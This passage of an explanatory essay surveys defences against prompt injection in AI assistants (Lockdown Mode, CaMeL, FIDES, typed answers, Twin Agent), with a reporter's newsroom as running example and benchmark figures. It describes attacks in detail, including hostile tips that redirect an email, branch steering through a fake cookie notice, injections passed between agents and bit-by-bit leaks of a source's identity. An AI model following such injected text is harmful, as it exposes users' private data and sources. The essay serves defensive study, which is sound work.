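This somewhat weakens an argument for controlling exits. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode and called exits by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. He also liked that no AI system decides whether to apply the restrictions, since an attacker might manipulate one. Both points hold for the exits that OpenAI knows about, but an attacker needs only one that it missed.

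Limiting the data ChatGPT can read protects even against exits that nobody has discovered. Lockdown Mode is therefore most useful for private material that ChatGPT must read to do its task. It isn't a good reason to connect a mailbox the task doesn't require.

Each new feature OpenAI adds makes the problem harder, because somebody has to work out how data could leave through it and whether Lockdown Mode covers that. In TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Check Point advises organisations to examine the applications and connectors around a model as well as the model itself. That is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but an individual reporter can't inspect ChatGPT's sandboxes and can only decide what to put into the chat.

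Despite these findings, Lockdown Mode makes theft harder for anyone without an undiscovered flaw to exploit, which probably includes most criminals who send injections by email. Only the November attack was shown to work against the mode, and OpenAI had closed all three exits before Check Point published. To use an exit, an attacker also has to get hostile text into the chat and have the model follow it. A newspaper investigating a government with its own hackers should assume the mode offers less protection.

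### Whether it should be optional

OpenAI said the mode was for a small number of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, recommended it for people at higher risk because of "who they are, what they work on", or the data they handle, a description that fits many investigative reporters. Stuckey argued that the loss of features is worthwhile for these users.

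There is a reasonable case for leaving the mode off by default. Live browsing, images and connected apps are among the main reasons people use ChatGPT, and someone planning a holiday has little to lose from an attack. OpenAI also thinks users should be able to decide which risks to accept with their private data.

To help them decide, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. The labels mark a short list of features in ChatGPT and Codex, and also appeared in Atlas before OpenAI retired it. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the setting that gives the agent internet access, next to options that restrict it to certain sites and kinds of request. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it considers the feature safe enough for general use.

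Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attempt to steal data. They do include some protection, such as sandboxes, monitoring and checks on web addresses. But OpenAI more or less concedes his point when it explains the labels, saying that some network features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". It also doesn't promise complete protection with Lockdown Mode on.

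The weakness in OpenAI's position is that people have to know they are at risk before they can choose the mode. A local reporter who covers school sports may receive one confidential document a year, and is unlikely to have changed a security setting in advance. Anyone who sometimes handles private material would be safer leaving Lockdown Mode on and turning it off only for chats that need the live web and contain nothing sensitive. A reporter who forgot to change the setting would then get a failed search rather than expose a source's name.

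### Settings in other assistants

Other companies offer parts of this protection in separate settings. Microsoft's reported option to exclude outside mail from Copilot's answers reduces the hostile text that reaches the model but doesn't close the exits through which data could leave. Anthropic's site allowlist for Claude in Chrome closes many exits through the browser, but not those on approved sites.

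People who use other assistants can imitate some of Lockdown Mode by disconnecting outside accounts and, where the product allows it, turning off web search and internet access for any code the assistant runs. They should do this before uploading a confidential document, since the document stays in the context afterwards. Checking the settings again after an update also helps, because a company may add a new connected feature and switch it on by default.

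## A planner that never reads the mail: CaMeL

With Lockdown Mode on, the same model still reads strangers' text and chooses the next action. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed giving these jobs to two models, much as OpenSSH's programmers split their server into two processes.

### Two models and sealed variables

In Willison's design, the privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but is never exposed to untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model, sits between them.

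Suppose the reporter asks for a summary of the latest tip. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the tip. The controller stores the text in a variable, $VAR1, and returns only the variable's name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and signals that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to show $VAR2 to the reporter.

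The privileged model can pass the tip on but has no access to its contents. If the tip contains an instruction to forward a source's mail, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model can't forward anything.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, it makes the assistant clumsier, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

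### The value an attacker can still change

Two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that he hadn't known about the gap and explains their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

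The privileged model can plan to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document, and send it, all without reading the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes therefore can't add a step to the plan. But hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model, which extracts the address, return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

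Willison's design protects control flow (the choice and order of actions) but not data flow (the movement of values into those actions).

### Tags on every value

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), also protects the data flow. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It works from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, so text from strangers can't influence the program.

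An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its restrictions, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or blocks the call. The system can ask the user about a blocked call. Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler similarly attached permission to particular files. Security engineers call such permissions capabilities, which is where CaMeL gets its name.

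### One request, with an honest tip and a hostile one

Suppose the reporter tells the assistant: "Send my editor the document named in the latest tip." The tip mentions a harbour lease, and the newspaper already has a copy on its shared drive. The privileged model sees only the reporter's sentence and the list of tools. It might write this program:

```
tip    = get_latest_tip()
name   = quarantined_model("Which document does this tip name?", tip)
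doc    = find_on_drive(name)
editor = look_up_contact("my editor")
send_email(to=editor, attachment=doc)
```

The newspaper's policy for outgoing mail might be:

```
before send_email(to, attachment):
    if "to" came from untrusted content:         ask the reporter
    if "to" may not read "attachment":           ask the reporter
    otherwise:                                   send
```

With an honest tip, the interpreter fetches the text and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model returns "Harbour lease", and the name inherits the tag. The interpreter finds the lease on the drive and records who can open it, including the editor. The editor's address comes from the reporter's contacts, so it is trusted. Both checks pass, and the interpreter sends the email without interrupting the reporter.

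If a hostile tip contains an instruction to find a source's messages and forward them to an outside address, the system doesn't carry it out, because the program has no line that does this and the tip can't add one. The attacker can only influence the quarantined model's answer.

The attacker might make it return "Confidential source list". The interpreter finds that file and prepares to email it to the editor. The address passes the first check, as before. If only the reporter can open the list, the second check fails, and the reporter gets a question about a file they never meant to send. If the editor can open it too, the email goes out and the editor gets the wrong document, though the attacker doesn't receive the list.

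If the reporter had asked the assistant to send the lease to "the person named in the tip", the address would also have come from the tip. The first check would have held the email until the reporter approved it. CaMeL closes the gap in Bob's case with this check.

The newspaper could write a stricter policy that also rejects any attachment chosen based on untrusted text. This would stop the assistant from sending the source list to anyone, but also from sending the harbour lease, because the stranger's text determined the file name in both cases. The tags record where a name came from, but that isn't enough to determine whether it is the right file.

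### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's actions stay within the program that the privileged model wrote from trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which existing branches run, but it can't add new ones. Second, every tool call must satisfy the policies.

Both parts hold no matter how persuasive the hostile text is, because ordinary software enforces them. Sending more tips doesn't help an attacker add a line to the program.

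The guarantee depends on the usual assumptions for systems of this kind, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists as a trustworthy user, planning model and tool code. If a user pastes a hostile prompt into the chat, as in Check Point's first attack on ChatGPT, CaMeL treats it as the user's own request.

CaMeL also can't prevent the privileged model from making its own mistakes in the plan, such as looking up the wrong Chris. But the whole program is written before any of it runs, so a user could review it once instead of approving each step. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that people review whole plans more carefully than single commands.

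False content can also get through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or trigger a second email, but it can rewrite the schedule. A hostile tip could likewise distort the reporter's summary, as it could with Lockdown Mode on.

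The design also helps protect secrets, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the mail. Willison notes that the quarantined model has an easier job, so it could be a smaller model on the user's own computer. A reporter could then use a powerful commercial model for planning without sending it any tips, although a request that names a source would still reveal the name to that company.

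### AgentDojo and the cost in finished tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2024. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. To measure security, researchers plant hostile text in the data that the agent reads during a task. Software then measures how often the agent finishes the user's task (its utility) and how often it does what the attacker wanted (the attack success rate).

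Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support this for security but also show a heavy loss of utility. In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended agent completed 87.0% of the tasks, while the same agent model with CaMeL and its policies completed 40.4%. The attack success rate fell from 28.3% to 0.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

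Both papers propose competing systems, so their researchers had little incentive to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. *Kairos* reports that its own system completed 84.6% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 1.3%. That would be a much better trade-off if the 1.3% held up against adaptive attacks, but most defences in Nasr and colleagues' study did not keep their low rates under such attacks.

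Some of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares results on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard, whose policies are similar to CaMeL's, completed 15 tasks with its policies off and eight with them on, while CaMeL completed seven with its policies on. TypeGuard's developers found that many of the tasks involve "flows that no secure policy would admit". Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks have a similar problem, because they require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and an agent that safely refuses loses points.

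Asking the user can recover some of these tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a system that lets the agent act on a piece of untrusted data once the user endorses it. This restored the lost tasks but made some attacks more likely to succeed.

CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. In a test with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

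### FIDES and its two labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same ideas more flexibly. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then:

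R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, which Marco isn't supposed to see yet. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco unless Alex approves.

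This rule would stop the reporter's assistant from sending a source's words to the wrong Chris, because that Chris wasn't on the source's email. But it would also block the assistant from sending a summary of the tips to the right editor, who wasn't a recipient of the tips either.

A second rule can solve this problem by letting the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. If a newsroom requires every email to satisfy at least one of the two rules, the reporter can deliberately share a tip with the editor, but a stranger can't cause the assistant to share anything with people who aren't permitted to read it. *Flowsh* (2026) applies both rules to the commands an agent runs on a computer.

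Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time and lets its planner see the trusted parts of each result. The software hides only data that would make the planner's context less trustworthy. The planner can open a hidden value if it needs to, but its context then counts as untrusted and the rules restrict what the agent can do next.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

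| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With rules, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded results that the benchmark misjudged or that the rules allowed by design. The rules therefore provided the security, and hiding untrusted text let the agent do more work under them. Travel tasks were an exception because the rules already allowed most of the tools they needed.

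With the four settings weighted equally, the ordinary agent completed 84.3% of its tasks, FIDES without rules 60.6%, and FIDES with rules 50.0%. More than two thirds of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in working with hidden values. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, the gap between the ordinary agent and FIDES without rules shrank from 23.7 percentage points to 6.3. Both models are now old, so this part of the loss should be smaller today. Better models won't help as much with tasks that the rules forbid.

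### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building narrower agents, designed so that untrusted input cannot trigger any consequential action after the agent reads it. They describe six ways to do this, including Willison's design and CaMeL's.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
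|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests nobody anticipated, and any work on the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads untrusted content | Changing course; hostile text can still alter what an action contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Tasks that require reading documents together |
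| Dual model | One model plans with sealed variables, and another reads the text | Plans that respond to the text; hostile text can still alter a value |
| Code then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks it can't fully program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that might have improved the answer |

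The last pattern is for cases where the user's own request may be hostile, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into a discount.

Map-reduce suits the first sorting of a tips inbox. If a separate model reads each tip and may answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", the hostile tip may end up marked urgent, but it can't change how the other eleven are marked. The reporter would still have to read the urgent ones. The pattern wouldn't work for finding tips that contradict each other, because some model would have to read several tips together.

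### Rules, rigid plans and side channels

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden in a passage that Willison quotes, and warn that users asked too many questions may approve everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies. Yan's study supports his concern. A newsroom with technical staff could write a handful of rules for everyone, but a freelancer would depend on the developer's defaults.

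The labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may since have forwarded it to others. Missing those later readers is a safe error, since it leads to unnecessary questions. Marking a stranger's text as trusted is worse, because the rules then let it influence actions.

A fixed plan causes trouble when the right actions depend on what the agent reads. No planner can write a complete program for "do whatever my editor's latest email asks" without seeing the email. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks were of this kind, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks were. AgentDojo may also be too easy in this respect. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses tasks that change as the agent works, every defence tested with GPT-4o sharply reduced the model's utility.

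CaMeL also detects a forbidden action only when the program reaches it. By then the program may have run for a long time, and CaMeL can't write a new plan. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any of it runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan, for example by adding a missing approval step. Rules that depend on particular values, such as who may read a certain file, can still be checked only when the program runs.

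Information can leak without anyone copying it. If the reporter's program opens a company's website only when a source's email mentions that company, whoever runs the website could learn something about the email from the visit. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, known as side channels, or leaks through the timing of actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would have prohibited nearly every action visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything private.

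### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly build assistants from several agents, with one agent handing out work to the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such an assistant can be vulnerable even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

The researchers built a system with three agents: a coordinator, an agent that could search a database, and an agent that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same details to an outside email address.

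The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs correctly. The coordinator then included the summary, which contained the hostile text, in its instruction to the third agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hostile text and wrote a program that also emailed the details to the attacker. Willison had warned in 2023 against passing one model's output to another in this way.

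The agents in this test had no policies, but a rule about recipients might not have helped. The attacker's address was now in the third agent's own program, so it would have looked like something the user had supplied.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions separately from data when agents communicate, so each privileged model reads only the instructions. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited this weakness, but an attacker who knows about it can target it, as the researchers did. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected versions, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

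### Agents that work from the screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that look at a screen and click. A policy can check a request to send an email because the request includes the recipient. But a request to click gives only a position on the screen, and the click could log in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is there.

The planner also can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write programs with many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if a website shows it. A quarantined model then checked the screen to determine which condition applied. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

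The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and report that it kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. With five attempts allowed per task, it completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the protection, which gives the 57% figure. On a single attempt, it completed 31, or 28%. The single-attempt figure is more realistic for tasks such as sending email, where a failed attempt may already have done harm.

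The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

Attackers can't add actions to these programs, but they can mislead the agent about which branch to take, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having a second model check each click, but attacks got past both defenses.

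*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a firmer limit. The system decides which websites and tools each branch may use before any model looks at the screen, and nothing on the screen can add to the list. If a task needs a security-critical value that no approved source can supply, the system asks the user for it. An imitation cookie notice could still attract a click, but it couldn't take the agent to a website outside the list. Much like Google's lists of origins for Chrome's agent, this protection can't stop an attack that stays within an approved site.

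### The first products

Google says that Willison's design and CaMeL partly inspired the User Alignment Critic in Chrome. But Chrome's main planner still reads web pages, so Chrome doesn't have CaMeL's guarantee.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. A hostile report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but FIDES then blocks the comment because the file is labeled "private". By default, FIDES also hides the text of such reports from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one.

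However, the feature by default treats everything from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads email, a stranger's message would pass as trustworthy. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more actions until developers added the labels.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to the software that connects assistants to GitHub. They have added experimental support for these labels to GitHub's command-line coding agent. The labels mark files and discussions from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted. But if an employee pasted a stranger's bug report into a private project, the stranger's text would count as trusted. Reddy and Gujral's proposal to separate internal documents from outside email has the same weakness.

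## Letting a little information through: typed answers and short hints

CaMeL's planner has to finish its program before the assistant opens any mail. The program can include branches for what the mail might contain, but not for requests the planner couldn't foresee. To handle those requests, an assistant has to let some information from the untrusted text reach the model that holds the permissions. Developers can limit how much gets through and what form it takes.

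Costa and colleagues illustrate FIDES with a user who asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES plans one step at a time, so the planner's next step depends on whether there is such a request. The quarantined model reads the emails, and the software lets it answer only "true" or "false". If the answer is true, the model also extracts the date, time and participants into a hidden variable, which the calendar tool uses without showing it to the planner.

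A hostile email can make the answer wrong and put a false meeting in the calendar, but it can't give the planner a new instruction, because the planner receives only one of two words that the developer chose. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because few of its tasks needed it, so their results don't show how much the feature helps.

### Counting the bits

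A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit. If a channel allows k different messages, each message can carry at most log₂ k bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to software that checks each message against a fixed list. If the list has D entries, the limit is log₂(D + 1) bits, because a rejected message counts as one more possibility. The limit holds even if an attacker controls the model, because filtering its output can't add information.

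| What may cross the boundary | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three tasks | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of 63 hourly slots in a week | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

The last two rows assume the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard. Ordinary English uses only a small part of that capacity, but that is enough for a short command.

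Small leaks of private data add up by the same arithmetic. Suppose a newspaper's source is one of 200 employees at a company. Eight yes-or-no answers can single out one person among 256, so an attacker who could extract one chosen bit each time the assistant ran could identify the source in eight runs. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, most systems that control information flow tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, because an outsider can learn something from whether a program finishes. An outsider can also learn from a step the program doesn't take.

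### When one bit is enough

Capacity measures how many different messages can get through, but not how much harm each can do. Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A choice among these three carries only about 1.6 bits, but the last one sends someone's mail to another person. FIDES would still need its rules about recipients to make that choice safe.

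Even a single bit, such as a yes-or-no answer, could expose a newspaper's source. An assistant might check whether a source has agreed to be named and, if so, add the name to the article. An impostor's email that changed the answer from no to yes would then reveal the source's name in the article, even though the planner never received a hostile instruction.

This is a form of branch steering, an attack that Foerster and colleagues identified in agents that work from a screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* tested it on a benchmark of 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. On the 74 attack set-ups that all the agents could run, attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, barely less than the 90.5% against an ordinary agent. These figures include attacks that altered a value or redirected a request,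 so they don't measure the danger of a single bit by itself. But they show that writing the plan in advance gives little protection if hostile text can still affect which branch the agent follows and which values it uses.

The paper's own system, COBRA, also fixes in advance what each branch may do. It stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and wrongly blocked four of 138 legitimate runs. The limits had to be specific. In a separate test on GitLab and Reddit, restricting the agent to approved sites stopped the five attacks that tried to reach other sites, but none of the 14 that misused an approved site. When the researchers also listed the permitted operations on each site, all 19 attacks failed.

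COBRA can't check whether a yes-or-no answer is true. If permission to act depends on a fact that only untrusted text can supply, its planner is supposed to ask the user before the task starts. In the newspaper's case, the assistant would ask the reporter whether the source had agreed, and the reporter could phone the source to confirm.

### Answers in fixed types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns typed answers into a general method for developers. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The quarantined agent can also fill sealed variables, as in Willison's design.

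The researchers argue that none of these types can express an instruction. That is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but less so for a whole number with no size limit. A number with 198 digits could encode any 100-character message, and a list of small numbers could spell out text, though this would matter only if the privileged model decoded the message. Jacob and colleagues guard against such attacks by capping the length of lists, and developers should limit the size of numbers too.

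They built three agents to test the method. The first shops online and must consider product reviews, which anyone can write. Its quarantined part turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. In the test, a hostile review was written to scare the agent away from a competitor's product. With typed answers, such a review can lower a score but can't pass the agent an instruction to leave the page. The revised design uses the median score, so a few false reviews have little effect as long as most are honest.

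The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined part reads the other person's messages and passes on a list of hourly slots. The privileged part compares these with the user's calendar, and a third agent writes the reply without seeing the other person's emails. When a hostile correspondent asked for the user's whole calendar, an ordinary agent leaked private details in 63 of 100 attempts, and the protected one never did. The meeting's topic and any video link go into the calendar through a sealed variable that the privileged part never reads. The user still sees them, so a malicious link could reach them.

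The third agent fixes software bugs. Its quarantined part reads the bug report and a read-only copy of the code, then passes on the number of the faulty file and the relevant lines. The privileged part has to fix the bug without reading the report.

| Agent | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent | Tasks completed with typed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% |
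| Fixing bugs, first version (September 2025) | 49.7% | 14.6% |
| Fixing bugs, revised version (May 2026) | 68.3% | 45.0% |

No attack succeeded against any of the agents with typed answers. The shopping and calendar agents lost no utility, because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything they need. A bug report is harder to reduce to typed answers, since much of its value is in the explanation. The revised bug fixer completed about two thirds as many tasks as the unprotected one, compared with less than a third in the first version. The unprotected agent also improved between versions, so the progress may not come entirely from better typed answers.

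Typed answers don't stop deception. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media. Someone could mislead the agent by posting many negative comments about a company. They also acknowledge that deciding which fields to allow can be hard. A developer has to do this separately for each application, but users then don't have to answer security questions while the agent works, which they may have to do with CaMeL.

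The method suits routine jobs such as sorting a newspaper's tips. A developer could let the quarantined model choose one of eight desks, say whether the tip is urgent, and say whether it has an attachment. These answers allow 32 possible messages, or five bits, which is enough to route the tip to the right reporter. But they don't indicate what the tip alleges, so they can't be used to find related documents in the archive.

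### Two agents in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. It can use its owner's email, calendar and files, so a hostile email could do a lot of damage. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested splitting the email work between two agents. A reader agent, which has no tool for sending mail, opens the emails and stores a summary. An actor agent can send mail but receives only that summary.

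In the full design, the summary comes in a structured format called JSON, with separate fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. This is much less restrictive than Jacob and colleagues' method, because the summary field still contains free text.

The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge by Microsoft in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. From its 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao selected 22,899 distinct attacks that had succeeded in the first phase. They tried these on a single OpenClaw agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and 649 (2.8%) succeeded. They then used those 649 to compare the defences.

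| Set-up | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100%, by selection |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents without structured messages | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents clearly helped more than structuring the messages, especially when the attacker wanted the assistant to send out budget figures. Structured messages alone let 28.3% of those attacks through, while both two-agent versions stopped them all.

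However, the way Cheng and Tsao selected the attacks makes the defences look somewhat better than they are. Each of the 649 had beaten the single agent once, but a language model's output can vary between runs, so some would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The researchers give no repeat run that would show how many. The difference between two successes and none is also too small to establish that structured messages add any protection once the agents are separate.

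These attacks predate this defence and were written for an assistant with one agent. Cheng and Tsao used only one model and did not test adaptive attacks designed to survive the reader's summary. Even for attacks like those they tested, no successes in 649 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.5%.

The researchers describe the defence as structural, which is only partly right. The reader has no tool for sending mail, so an injected instruction can't make it send any. But by their own count, 63.7% of the injections leaked into the reader's summaries. A program checked the summaries for suspicious text but, for the experiment, let everything through. The actor therefore often received some hostile content, and the low attack success rate depended on gpt-5-mini not acting on it.

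Cheng and Tsao also give no figure for utility. An actor that never sent mail would also have scored a perfect 0%. In two of the four scenarios, the user had asked only for a summary, so removing the tool for sending mail would have stopped the attacks without losing anything the user wanted. The experiment would have been more informative if the agents had also needed to send some legitimate messages.

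### Twin Agent and the length of a hint

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets free text cross the boundary but keeps it very short. It uses two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads untrusted content but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent takes those actions but can't read the untrusted content directly.

At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and decides whether the Safe Agent needs a hint to continue. Because the two agents already share most of the context, the hint only has to supply the detail missing for the next action, not summarise everything the Explore Agent has read.

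Suppose a reporter asks the assistant to deal with the editor's latest email. The Explore Agent reads it and sends the hint "Editor needs the harbour lease by 5 pm." The Safe Agent can then search the shared drive for the lease. If it finds two versions, the Explore Agent can send another hint identifying the one the editor asked for. CaMeL's planner would have had to plan for the editor's request before the assistant opened the email, and a developer would have struggled to predict the right typed fields.

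In the tests, each hint could have at most 100 or 200 characters, and the software shortened or blocked anything longer. A detector, a language model instructed to look for prompt injections, then checked the hint and blocked it if it seemed suspicious. In the bug-fixing tests, the Safe Agent was also instructed to treat hints as untrusted background information.

The character limit can't provide security alone. An instruction to send a named file to an outside address fits into 100 characters, and an attacker may be able to influence many hints during one task. Hu and colleagues rely on the assumption that short injections rarely work on strong models, and even more rarely when they must also get past the detector. They observe that the latest models can still be attacked, but successful attacks tend to be long.

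Their own tests partly support this. When they raised the limit from 50 to 200 characters, the agent completed more tasks but also became easier to attack. However, longer attacks aren't always stronger. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use outside tools, tested GPT-4.1 on financial tasks and found that attacks worked best at around 500 characters, with the success rate falling to 50% at 700. Those attacks used a different route and an older model, so they don't refute the assumption about 100-character hints, but they are a reason to doubt that length reliably measures danger.

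Hu and colleagues tested the design on three benchmarks. They added hostile instructions to SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. They also used AgentDojo, on which CaMeL was also tested, and 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent involving customer records and finance.

| Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
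| | Two agents, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary agent | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ordinary agent | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

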